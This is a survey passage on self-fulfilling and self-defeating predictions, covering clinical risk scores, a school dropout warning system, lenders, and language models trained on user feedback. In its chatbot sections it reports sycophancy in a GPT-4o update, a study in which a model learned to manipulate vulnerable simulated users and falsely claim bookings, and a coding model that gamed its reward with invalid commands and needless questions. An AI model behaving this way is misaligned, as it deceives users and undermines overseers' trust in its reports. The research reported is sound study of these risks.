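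### When withholding treatment makes a prediction come true

Doctors sometimes use risk scores to reserve a burdensome or scarce treatment for the patients they expect to do best. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model used this way can harm patients while its measured accuracy improves.

Their example is a cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. The treatment has side effects, so the centre wants to treat fewer people. It builds a model that uses the growth rate of a patient's tumour to predict whether the patient will survive six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most.

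Suppose 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. With radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow tumours and 40 with fast tumours survive for six months. Without it, 60 with slow tumours still survive, but only 20 with fast tumours do.

| | Survivors, slow tumours | Survivors, fast tumours | Ranking accuracy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
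| Model in use, fast tumours untreated | 60 | 20 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Model retrained, fast tumours untreated | 60 | 20 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

Ranking accuracy is again the chance of putting a random pair in the right order, in this case a survivor and a patient who died, with ties counting as half. When the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, this equals the average of the share of survivors who were in the group with the better prediction and the share of those who died who were in the other group. When everyone gets treatment, 60 of the 100 survivors have slow tumours and 60 of the 100 patients who die have fast ones, so ranking accuracy is 0.60. Once the centre uses the model, 60 of the 80 survivors have slow tumours (75%) and 80 of the 120 patients who die have fast ones (67%), so ranking accuracy rises to 0.71.

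The model looks better even though twenty more people have died. Its squared error has also fallen, although it predicted 40% survival for patients with fast tumours and only 20% survived. Retraining corrects that prediction to 20%, which lowers the error again and makes treating these patients appear even less worthwhile. If the centre treats only patients with a predicted survival above 50%, the retrained model is stable. The new records include no treated patients with fast tumours, so they contain no evidence that 40% would have survived with treatment.

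The general proof assumes that doctors used to treat either everyone or no one, and that the model now splits patients into two groups by one yes-or-no feature. Only one group's treatment then changes. If the treatment helps both groups but doctors now give it only to the group with the better outlook, that group gains if no one was treated before, and the other group loses if everyone was. Either change widens the gap between the groups and makes them easier to rank, so ranking accuracy rises whether patients are helped or harmed. This result doesn't depend on how accurate the model was on the old data.

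Van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated results for a range of plausible treatment effects and found harmful cases in which the treatment worked about equally well in both groups. The harm therefore doesn't depend on fast-growing tumours responding better. In some cases, ranking accuracy rose by more than 0.1.

None of this uses data from patients, so it doesn't show how often such harm happens. But doctors do use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, partly to avoid aggressive treatment that they expect to be futile. Whether this harms patients depends on how much they would have gained from treatment, which can't be learned from data on untreated patients. The example also counts only survival, and a patient might reasonably prefer a shorter life without the side effects.

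### Prevention that makes a good model look wrong

The opposite happens when doctors give an effective treatment to the people at highest risk. Suppose 100 people have a 30% chance of a heart attack and 100 others have a 10% chance, and the model predicts both figures correctly. Without treatment, there are 40 heart attacks and the model's ranking accuracy is 0.66. If doctors instead give the high-risk group a drug that cuts its risk to 10%, there are 20 heart attacks, split evenly between the groups, and ranking accuracy is 0.50, the same as guessing. If the drug cuts the risk to 5%, ranking accuracy falls to 0.41, because the high-risk group has fewer heart attacks than the other group.

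A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy would withdraw it, and 20 people a year would have avoidable heart attacks. If the hospital kept calculating the scores without acting on them, ranking accuracy would return to 0.66, and the model would seem to have improved.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this might be relevant to reports of poor accuracy in a widely used hospital model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Low accuracy could mean either that the model is bad or that doctors are acting on it successfully, and the accuracy figure alone doesn't show which.

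The meaning of a change in ranking accuracy depends on which patients the hospital treated before and which it treats now. The table lists the cases for their simple setting, except those in which outcomes do not change.

| Whom the model selects for treatment | Treatment before the model | If ranking accuracy rises | If ranking accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |
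| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with the best outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with the best outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

A hospital could use this table to interpret its own figures only if it had previously treated everyone or no one, and if nothing else changed at the same time. Most hospitals were already treating some patients and not others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave that case, and models with many features, to later work.

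They also prove that if a model is calibrated on the old data and stays calibrated once doctors use it, then using it has not changed outcomes. Either each group gets the same treatment as before, or the changes in treatment had no effect. A model that was calibrated on the old data and changes outcomes therefore loses its calibration, whether the change is good or bad.

This result applies to a model that is fitted before deployment and not retrained. A retrained model can be calibrated on its own data and still have a large effect on outcomes. In the earlier readmission example, the hospital score of 20% was accurate only because it led to extra care.

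### Simulated hospitals

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulates what happens when a hospital keeps retraining a model on records that its own predictions have affected. It uses records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019, about 10% of which ended in death. The simulation assumes that when the model wrongly predicts death, doctors believe it and give only palliative care. The patient then dies, and the recorded death appears to confirm the prediction. When the model wrongly predicts survival, the patient is treated but dies anyway, so the records show that the prediction was wrong.

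The model initially wrongly flagged 20% of the patients who would survive. This false positive rate kept rising over 50 rounds of updating, while the ranking accuracy of a logistic regression model stayed about the same.

A simplified example shows how both can happen. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients would survive with treatment. The model flags 180 of them, and they die. The hospital then resets the cutoff to flag 20% of survivors again, but its records now contain only 720. If the new model ranks patients in the same order, it flags patients like the 180 who died and 20% of patients like the other 720, for a total of 324 of next year's 900, or 36%. The rate rises to 49% the year after and then to 59%. Ranking accuracy, measured against what would have happened with treatment, stays the same because resetting the cutoff doesn't change the order of the patients.

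These assumptions are extreme. Deaths would rise from 100 to 280 in the first year, and a hospital would surely notice such an increase. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis. When they assumed that doctors followed the model only some of the time, the false positive rate rose much more slowly.

The simulations are more useful for comparing ways of retraining. Refitting the model on all past data was among the best methods, and refitting on the latest year alone was among the worst. This fits the earlier theoretical result that keeping old records can damp swings in a model's scores. Earlier work on the same hospital's records instead favoured using only the latest year, because a model trained that way adapts quickly when a hospital changes its computer system. For another type of model, a random forest, yearly updates improved ranking accuracy when there was no feedback,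 but with feedback the updated model did worse than one trained on data from 1996 and 1997 and never updated.

The best repair tested was to leave every patient the model had flagged out of the new training data. This worked almost as well as knowing exactly which deaths the model had caused. Dropping only the flagged patients for whom the model's confidence was lowest did worse than dropping recorded deaths at random.

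Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, made the opposite assumption, that doctors use predictions to help patients. They simulated models for predicting death and acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports the results for three scenarios:

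| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Hospital uses a kidney model, then builds a new model that predicts death | The new model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Hospital uses both models at once | Each lowers the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Specificity is the share of patients without the bad outcome whom the model doesn't flag, so lower specificity means more false alarms. Adam and colleagues found more false alarms when doctors made the predictions come true, and this study found more when doctors prevented the predicted outcomes. More false alarms after retraining are therefore a sign of feedback, but they don't show whether patients are better or worse off.

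The second scenario shows that one model can distort the data used to build another. A team building a hospital's first model for predicting death might think no model had influenced its records, when a kidney model had already changed which patients died. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* therefore stresses the need to track which patients a prediction has affected.

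Retraining does help when something other than the model causes the changes. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on emergency department data from 2016 and 2017, then tested it on six later years that included the pandemic. Its average ranking accuracy was 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with retraining every three. A simulation that replays past admissions can't include patients' or doctors' responses to the new predictions, so it shows the benefit of retraining but not the harm that the feedback simulations are designed to measure. In a working hospital, either effect could be larger. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* argues that academic medicine still has no systematic science of retraining, although other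 industries treat it as routine.

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

In one of the longest real-world tests of a risk score, Wisconsin's education department scored middle-school students from 2012 to 2023 on their chance of finishing high school on time. The system, called DEWS, used more than 40 features, including test scores, family income and the make-up of the school. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) followed about 215,000 students whom DEWS scored in eighth grade.

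The system ranked students well, with a ranking accuracy of 0.80. Nearly 97% of the students it labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labeled high-risk.

The researchers tested whether the labels helped students by comparing those just above and just below the cutoffs, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. DEWS predicted each student's chance of graduating on time, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. It labeled students high-risk if the top of that range was below 78.5%, which put the cutoff at a prediction of about 75.5%. Students just below the cutoff were very similar to those just above it, but the department recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first. Any jump in graduation rates at the cutoff is therefore probably an effect of the label.

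| Change of label | Students near the cutoff | Estimated change in graduation, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to +11.6 |

The study did not find a reliable effect, but this does not show that there was none. Although it had data on more than 200,000 students, only a couple of thousand were close enough to a cutoff to provide evidence. An increase of 4.8 percentage points would be large, about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. About 11% of students got the high-risk label. If the label raised the graduation rate by that much for all of them, roughly 340 more students in each year group of 65,000 would graduate on time.

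Randomised trials of similar systems have also found little effect. In one, about half of 73 Midwestern schools adopted an early warning system. According to the Wisconsin study, chronic absence fell slightly after a year and no other measured outcome changed, but *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) says the system also reduced course failures. A second trial, in 41 schools over two years, had similar results. Both trials were too short to show much about graduation.

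Some students objected to the labels themselves. One former Milwaukee student told The Markup, in *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them." If teachers expect less of students labeled high risk, the prediction could become self-fulfilling. The estimates make it unlikely that being labeled high rather than moderate risk lowered graduation rates by more than about two percentage points on average, but they apply only to students near the cutoff and don't measure harm from being scored in the first place.

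The results may be weak because schools didn't know what to do with the scores. The department advised them to look at high-risk students first, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the department gave no set guidance on how to act and kept no systematic record of the help students received. About a third of districts didn't log on to the system in a typical year, but that can't fully explain the weak results, because the estimates in the table cover only districts that did log on.

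Perdomo, Britton and colleagues emphasise the explanation that Wisconsin could find the students at risk without much difficulty but lacked help that reliably worked. They built a second model that used only facts about schools and districts, so it gave every student in the same surroundings the same score. Of the 11% of students it ranked lowest, 68% graduated on time, compared with 61% for a model that also used individual records. Help that raised a student's chance of graduating by five percentage points would do about as much good in either group, so the extra accuracy would produce few extra graduates. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of all dropouts.

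This argument assumes that help works equally well for both groups, which the study could not test directly. Scoring whole schools also misses struggling students in good schools. About 10% of students had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the individual model but were not labeled high-risk by the school-based one. Still, the main point, that better predictions have little value without an effective response, is persuasive.

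In schools, scores also take years to affect the training data. DEWS retrained every year, but each model needed data on students who had already reached graduation age. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was trained on students who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. Scores are available from 2013–14 onward, so schools could have acted on earlier predictions for at least three of those five year groups. If the labels did raise graduation rates, later models would have started to underestimate the risk of similar students, but only about five years after schools first received the earlier students' scores.

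### Judging a model by its accuracy in use

The heart attack and radiotherapy models both changed outcomes, and in each case ranking accuracy suggested the opposite of the model's real effect. Comparing the original predictions with what happened is more informative. The radiotherapy model did harm, and 20% of patients with fast tumours survived instead of the 40% it had predicted. The heart attack model helped, and 10% of high-risk people had heart attacks instead of the predicted 30%.

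A hospital can make this comparison only if it keeps the original predictions. Once it retrains the model, the new predictions of 20% survival or 10% heart attacks match the records. An institution that reports only how well its latest model fits may therefore be discarding its best evidence of how its predictions changed outcomes.

The comparison can still mislead, because predictions can miss for reasons unrelated to anyone's response. DEWS consistently underestimated students' chances of graduating. For White students who actually graduated at a rate of 80%, it predicted a rate of about 35%, a gap of 45 points. Successful help would produce a gap in this direction, but the most optimistic estimate of the high-risk label's effect is about 12 points. Unless help was far more effective for students well below the cutoff, most of the gap must come from a fault in the model. The fault was smaller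 for non-White students, whose predicted rate was about 60% when their actual rate was 80%. The more accurate predictions put non-White students at a disadvantage, because schools that ranked everyone by score would have helped White students with the same real risk first.

The definition of a condition can also change. Doctors adopted a new definition of sepsis in 2016, and *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* reports that models trained on the old definition perform erratically against the new one. If a hospital's sepsis model became less accurate after 2016, the cause could have been successful treatment, a change in the patients, or a change in what doctors recorded as sepsis.

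A model can look accurate in a small trial and then fail when it is used more widely. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider an employment service that tries out a model in some of its job centres before using it everywhere. The model predicts who will be out of work for a long time, and the centres offer those people training. In the worst case for learning, people in the trial behave as the model predicts, while people elsewhere do the opposite.

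Suppose the trial centres have no free training places, and discouraged staff give up on high-risk job seekers, who stay unemployed as predicted. The model would look accurate there even though it did harm. At other centres, which have places to offer, high-risk job seekers find work, so the model would look inaccurate even though it helped them. Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how far a model's error can grow between a trial and wider use. These limits become looser as more people respond to the predictions, so the more a job centre changes people's prospects, the less it can guarantee from its own records about how the model will perform elsewhere.

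## Systems that gain by steering the people they learn from

A lender that refits its model every January adapts to a population that its own prices have changed. It compares all candidate models on the same loan records, so none can score better by making borrowers easier to predict. A system steers people when its training rewards it for changing them. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers or the training procedure compare models on data that each model has helped to produce.

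Suppose the lender in the coin example tries the stable model for a year in one region and the optimal model in another. The optimal model performs better, partly because its scores cause extra defaults among people with a missed payment. Nobody at the lender wanted the extra defaults, but the trial favoured the model that caused them.

In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) describe companies' choices about which algorithms to deploy as "human-driven RL". Reinforcement learning (RL) is a kind of trial-and-error training that makes actions more likely when a high reward follows them. On this view, a firm whose software only fits past data can still end up steering people, because its staff keep whichever version improves the firm's metrics.

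### The argument from hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) set out the general argument in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. It has four premises:

1. A system that predicts people can become more accurate by predicting better, or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict.
2. A measure of accuracy counts both kinds of gain equally, even if the designers want only better predictions.
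3. Ordinary training usually ignores the gain from changing people, because it reduces error on current data and never connects a prediction with its effect on later data.
4. A different training procedure can make that connection, even if the measure of accuracy stays the same.

If all four are true, developers can accidentally introduce steering by changing how they train a system. The fourth is the least obvious, and Krueger and colleagues tested it in three simulations.

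In the simplest example, a model predicts two random numbers that each average 0 and normally have a variance of 1. The honest forecast is 0 for both, which gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. But whenever the model forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number doesn't vary in the next round. Always forecasting just over 0.5 for the second number, and 0 for the first, adds about 0.25 to the second number's error but removes the first number's error of 1, so the total falls to about 1.25.

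Ordinary training produced honest forecasts. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a model at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to forecast more than 0.5 had lower errors later, so they could spread. With large populations, the forecasts often ended up dishonest, although the measure of error hadn't changed.

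In the second simulation, a player's reward depends on its current move and its previous one. Defecting raises the current reward by half a point and lowers the next one by a full point. The researchers set the learners to count only the current reward, so they should always have defected. Population-based training often made them cooperate instead. This happened even when selection took place after every round, probably because a copy that cooperates now usually cooperated in the previous round too, which raises its current reward. Q-learning, a standard method that uses no population, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, so setting a learner to count only the current reward doesn't guarantee that it will act as if future rewards don't matter.

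The third simulation was a news recommender. Showing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article were more likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate.

Krueger and colleagues built these effects on users into the simulation, so their results show that a training method can speed up such changes, not that real recommenders cause them. They also tested rotating the copies between separate groups of users so that no copy benefits from its own influence. This remedy largely worked in the two simpler tests but failed in the simulated recommender. Not all influence on users is bad, and they give the example of a collision alarm, which is supposed to change how people drive.

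### What the least-error forecast does to an outcome

In *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025) study how far a forecast that overshoots, like the optimal model's in the coin example, can move a yes-or-no outcome. In their model, positive feedback makes the outcome rate a weighted average of the forecast and the rate that would occur without any influence:

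rate = b × forecast + (1 − b) × uninfluenced rate

Negative feedback pulls the rate towards 100% minus the forecast, so a forecast of 70% pulls it towards 30%. The table uses their formulas with an uninfluenced rate of 70%.

| Feedback strength, b | Rate after an ordinary forecast of 70% | Forecast with the least error | Rate after that forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 62% | 61.4% | 63.7% |
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
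| 0.2 | 70% | 76.7% | 71.3% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 85% | 74.5% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 100% | 82% |

With positive feedback, the ordinary forecast is exactly right and does not change the rate, while minimising performative risk exaggerates the forecast and pushes the rate towards an extreme. With negative feedback, minimising performative risk moves the rate less than the ordinary forecast does. Whether the push is harmful depends on the outcome being forecast. Exaggerating the chance that a drug will work cures more patients if b reflects the placebo effect, whereas exaggerating the chance of default causes more defaults.

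Their analysis also shows how counting later data gives a forecaster a reason to steer people. Suppose b is 0.2 and the forecaster updates so often that people are always responding to the previous forecast. If only the current period's error counts, the best forecast is the true rate, 70%. If the next period's error also counts, with 90% of the weight, the best first forecast is 73.7%. This forecast raises the current error by about 0.0014 but reduces the weighted later error by about 0.0027, because the rate moves to 70.7%.

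These formulas assume a linear response that the forecaster fully knows. But in one simulation, an algorithm that started without this knowledge made extreme forecasts at random for four rounds, estimated the response from the results, and soon settled near the predicted values. A firm could do the same by experimenting on its users.

### Performative power and why competition limits it

A firm can gain from steering people only if it can influence them. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) define a measure of this ability. For each action open to the firm, such as deploying a new model, they take the average distance between people's data now and what they would be after the action. Performative power, P, is the largest of these averages. The data can be features, outcomes or behaviour, such as hours spent watching videos. Distances are never negative, so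 if a new ranking made half the users watch an hour more and the other half an hour less, P would be at least one hour, although average viewing would not change.

Fitting a model to past data and ignoring its influence raises a firm's loss by at most 4LP, where P is the firm's power and L is again the most that a model's loss can change when the data move by one unit. The data any model would produce lie within P of today's data, so the data from two models lie within 2P of each other. An estimate of one model's loss from another model's data can therefore be off by at most 2LP. Comparing two models can involve this error twice, once for each. If no model could change more than 1% of borrowers' outcomes, and the loss is squared error, ordinary fitting raises the lender's loss by at most 0.04, though the true increase may be much smaller.

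Competition reduces power because people will do less to get a service they could get elsewhere. Suppose a loan is worth £300 to an applicant, and closing a credit line costs the applicant £100 in inconvenience. A lender with no rivals could get the applicant to close three lines. If a rival offers a loan worth £250 without requiring any closures, the first lender's loan is worth only £50 more, so the applicant won't close any lines to get it.

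In Hardt and colleagues' model, competition between two lenders offering identical loans leaves neither with any power to steer applicants. Each already sets the lowest standard it can without losing money. If one raises its standard, its applicants go to the other and have no reason to change their files. This result requires perfect substitutes and applicants who always take the better offer, conditions that few real markets meet. Personalisation increases a firm's power, because a single cutoff affects mainly the people near it, while a firm that can set a different requirement for each person can push everyone to their limit.

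Competition can also bring lenders' models closer to the stable one. Suppose several lenders share the borrowers in the coin example, and defaults depend on the average of the lenders' scores. Each lender minimises its own error, allowing for its own influence on defaults. A single lender then chooses θ = 0.333, two lenders each choose 0.286, and ten each choose 0.256, while the stable model is at 0.25. If the ten colluded, they would choose 0.333 again. Competition reduces each lender's incentive to steer borrowers but doesn't weaken the feedback, so lenders that retrain together can still fail to settle.

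Hardt and colleagues also show how to find a lower limit for a firm's power from existing studies. In one study of search advertising, moving an advert from the second position to the first raised clicks by 0.0048 per showing, or 21% of the second position's average. The search company can therefore change users' clicks by at least that much. Hardt and colleagues stress that power differs from harm, and that a claim of harm needs further argument.

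### Chatbots that learn from approval

Chatbot developers also use reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a reward signal rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. When part of the reward comes from users' reactions, flattery or anything else that wins approval can raise it.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

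The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and with the small group of users who tried it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the users' response. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Because OpenAI made several changes at once, we can't tell from the episode how much the ratings contributed. The episode is also better evidence of pleasing people than of changing them, since neither account reports a shift in users' opinions or later ratings. But the user trial had the same weakness as the lender's regional trial, because it counted a favourable reaction to the new version as an improvement.

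In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from other language models playing the users. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in almost every case. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging simulated users to take drugs if they wanted to hear that, and telling users it had booked tickets when the booking had failed.

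In one set of conversations, training directly rewarded the model for steering users. Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the dangers, and more users made the harmful choice. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

They also tested what happens when only some users reward bad advice. Even when just 2% did, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and treated everyone else normally. Someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none of these users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often rated the manipulative models no worse than the original.

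Mixing safety examples into the training improved the models' scores on safety tests but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The researchers had written gullibility into the descriptions of the vulnerable users, and real vulnerable people may be harder to identify. The experiments therefore show that training on approval can lead a model to single out vulnerable people, but not how often this happens in real products.

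### Training from live use in 2026

The March 2026 paper *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* calls training on data prepared in advance the prevailing method and proposes learning from deployment instead. Cursor, which makes programming tools, already does this with its coding model, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company collects users' responses to the current version, turns them into rewards, retrains the model and tests it. It can release a new version every five hours.

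In a trial with users, code edits from the retrained model stayed in place 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. But Composer also learned to avoid bad ratings. Cursor had been discarding cases with invalid commands, so the model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected the reward in both cases.

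Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in live use, because users who are trying to get work done will notice them. This is plausible for a broken command but less convincing for behaviour that users like, as OpenAI's trial showed. Cursor found the excess of clarifying questions by monitoring how often the model edited code.

### Models that learn from generated text

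Text from one language model can also end up in the training data of the next. This is a feedback loop, but the models normally adapt to the data rather than steer it, because nothing in the training rewards a model for changing the data later models learn from.

Hardt cites early work by Shumailov and colleagues, among others, which found that repeated training on generated text can make models degenerate, an effect called model collapse. Models can degenerate by losing rare material. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of real text, and each new model learns word frequencies from 1,000 words written by the last. The first sample has a 37% chance of missing the word, and if it does, no later model will use it. Other researchers, including Gerstgrasser and colleagues, found that keeping real text in the training data, or adding new real text, can prevent collapse.

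Hardt (2026) explains this with the same rule that governs risk scores. If a fixed share of each round's training text comes from the latest model and the rest is real, that share is the feedback strength. With 90% generated text, each round removes a tenth of the difference between the model and real text, so less than a tenth remains after 22 rounds. The difference shrinks much more slowly if developers also keep all the old generated text. If they add one part real text to nine parts generated each round, running ten times as many rounds eventually removes only about a fifth of the remaining difference.

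In Hardt's analysis, a model that gets no new real text stays the same instead of collapsing, because Hardt assumes unlimited data, which rules out the sampling errors that eliminate rare words. The analysis shows why real text pulls a model back towards real language, but not how much real text a developer needs.

### Reactions instead of outcomes

Composer's invalid commands resemble a lender's refusals, since in both cases the system's own action determines whether anyone records an outcome. But Composer's training rewarded it for preventing failures from being recorded. A lender's model isn't rewarded for refusals when the lender fits it to past loans, though it could be if the lender chose between models by their error on the loans each one approved.

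Chatbots differ most from risk scores in the information they receive about outcomes. A lender eventually finds out whether a borrower repaid. A chatbot that advises someone to leave a job or stop taking a medicine rarely receives information about what happened next, so its reward depends on that person's reaction, often within minutes. A lender's model can cause a default but can't make it look like a repayment, whereas the model in the booking experiment received good ratings for tickets that didn't exist.

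If the loss measures disapproval instead of error, the optimal model is the one that pleases users most, even if it does so by changing what pleases them. A chatbot can also influence a user and receive the resulting rating within one conversation, whereas a lender's price takes months to affect its records.

Coding falls in between. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, and by then they can often tell whether a program runs. It may take years to find out whether other programmers can maintain it.

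## How to detect and measure feedback

A lender that retrains its model needs to know how much of each year's change in defaults its own scores caused. Most institutions monitor their models by comparing recent data with older data or by tracking the error rate. Neither method can distinguish feedback from drift with outside causes, because a recession and a score-based increase in loan prices can leave the same pattern in the records.

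*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) tested one monitor of each kind on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, in which predicting a certain label made similar cases more common later. The error monitor failed to detect the feedback in every test, because the feedback made cases easier to predict and could lower the error rate. The data monitor detected all but the weakest feedback when the model in use was causing it, but it raises the same alarm for any other drift.

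A stable error rate doesn't rule out feedback either. In the earlier example, borrowers default at a rate of 8% plus a fifth of their score. Retraining settles on a score of 10%, and 10% of them default every year. The squared error stays at 0.09, even though the score causes two in every ten defaults. If the lender then prices these loans as if the score were 5%, defaults fall to 9%. The 10% forecast is now too high, but its squared error falls to 0.082 because rarer defaults are easier to predict.

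To measure feedback, an institution has to compare people who received different scores or decisions for reasons unrelated to their risk. The methods differ mainly in where that variation comes from.

### Holdouts

A holdout is a randomly chosen group for whom the institution ignores or overrides the score. In the earlier readmission example, 30% of patients would return without extra care, and a score of 20% brings enough care to cut the rate to 20%. If the hospital gives a random subset of these patients ordinary care whatever their score, 30% of them return, and the ten-point difference between the two groups is the outcome effect. An epidemic would affect both groups, so it would not be mistaken for feedback.

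Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, derive the number of people needed in each group. If the two outcome rates are p and q, and the test allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, the number is

N = 3.84 × (p + q)(2 − p − q) / (2(p − q)²)

For rates of 20% and 30%, the formula gives 144 people in each group. At that size the expected difference only just reaches significance, so the test would miss it about half the time. An 80% chance of finding it takes roughly twice as many people, 294 in each group. For rates of 10% and 11%, the formula gives about 7,200, and an 80% chance takes nearly 15,000. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects that are too small to find with the people available.

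One test is to assign predictions at random while an institution is still collecting its training data, which can reveal whether predictions affect outcomes before anyone deploys a model. The test relies on the effect being the same for everyone. If high scores helped half the patients and harmed the other half by the same amount, average outcomes would be the same for high and low scores, and the test would not detect the effect.

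Holdouts miss most strategic responses. Applicants who close credit lines to improve their scores do so before they know whether they are in the holdout, so the altered files appear in both groups. A lender that draws its holdout from people who have already applied also learns nothing about people its prices deterred from applying. The comparison is also valid only if the two groups don't affect each other. If nurses spend less time on holdout patients because they are busy with high-scoring patients, the comparison overstates the benefit of the score.

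### Accepting some refused applicants at random

Selective observation needs a different test, because the lender has no outcomes for the people it refuses. Suppose the model rejects 30,000 applicants and the lender approves a random 1% of them anyway. If 25% of these 300 borrowers default and the lender loses $4,000 on each default, it loses $300,000 in total, before counting the interest from the other 225. The standard error of the default rate is √(0.25 × 0.75/300), or 2.5 percentage points.

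| Refused applicants accepted | Loss if 25% default | Standard error, percentage points | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $30,000 | 7.9 | 10% to 40% |
| 75 | $75,000 | 5.0 | 15% to 35% |
| 300 | $300,000 | 2.5 | 20% to 30% |
| 1,200 | $1,200,000 | 1.25 | 22.5% to 27.5% |

Halving the standard error requires a sample four times as large, which costs four times as much. Suppose the lender would profit from lending to the applicants it refuses if fewer than 20% of them defaulted. If their true default rate is 25%, a sample of 300 would rule out 20% a little over half the time, and a sample of 75 would do so only about one time in five.

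Even 300 loans provide little information about particular kinds of applicant. If the refused applicants fall into ten groups of equal size, the lender gets 30 loans from each. Suppose one group's true default rate is only 10%, and three of its 30 borrowers default. That result is compatible with any true rate from about 3% to 26%, so the lender still could not tell that it was turning away 3,000 good customers a year.

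Random acceptance assumes that staff do not overrule the random selection and that the applicants selected take the loan. If the safer applicants have found credit elsewhere, the estimated default rate will be too high. The method also does not measure how the interest rate affects repayment or how applicants strategically change their behavior in response to the model.

The lender can get more from the same number of loans by accepting more applicants near its cutoff, where its decisions are most likely to change. Suppose 10,000 of the refused applicants are near the cutoff and would default at 15%, and the other 20,000 would default at 30%. The lender accepts 2% of the first group and 0.5% of the second, making 200 loans to the first and 100 to the second. The loss falls to $240,000, and the standard error of the estimated default rate near the cutoff falls from 3.6 percentage points to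 2.5. But the standard error for all refused applicants rises from 2.5 points to 3.2.

However, only 20% of these borrowers (60 of 300) default, while the true rate among the refused is 25%. Weighting each loan by one divided by its chance of acceptance, as in the patrol example, recovers the 25%. The lender can do this only if it logged that chance when it made each decision. Logging doesn't help where a fixed cutoff decides every case, because the chance is then always 0 or 1. Weighting also can't correct for people who never applied, or for files that applicants altered to suit the old model.

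### Recording the score as an input

A lender can also store the score each borrower received and train a second model that predicts default from the borrower's features and that score. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) study this method in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. If the method works, the lender can estimate how often borrowers would default under a new scoring model before deploying it.

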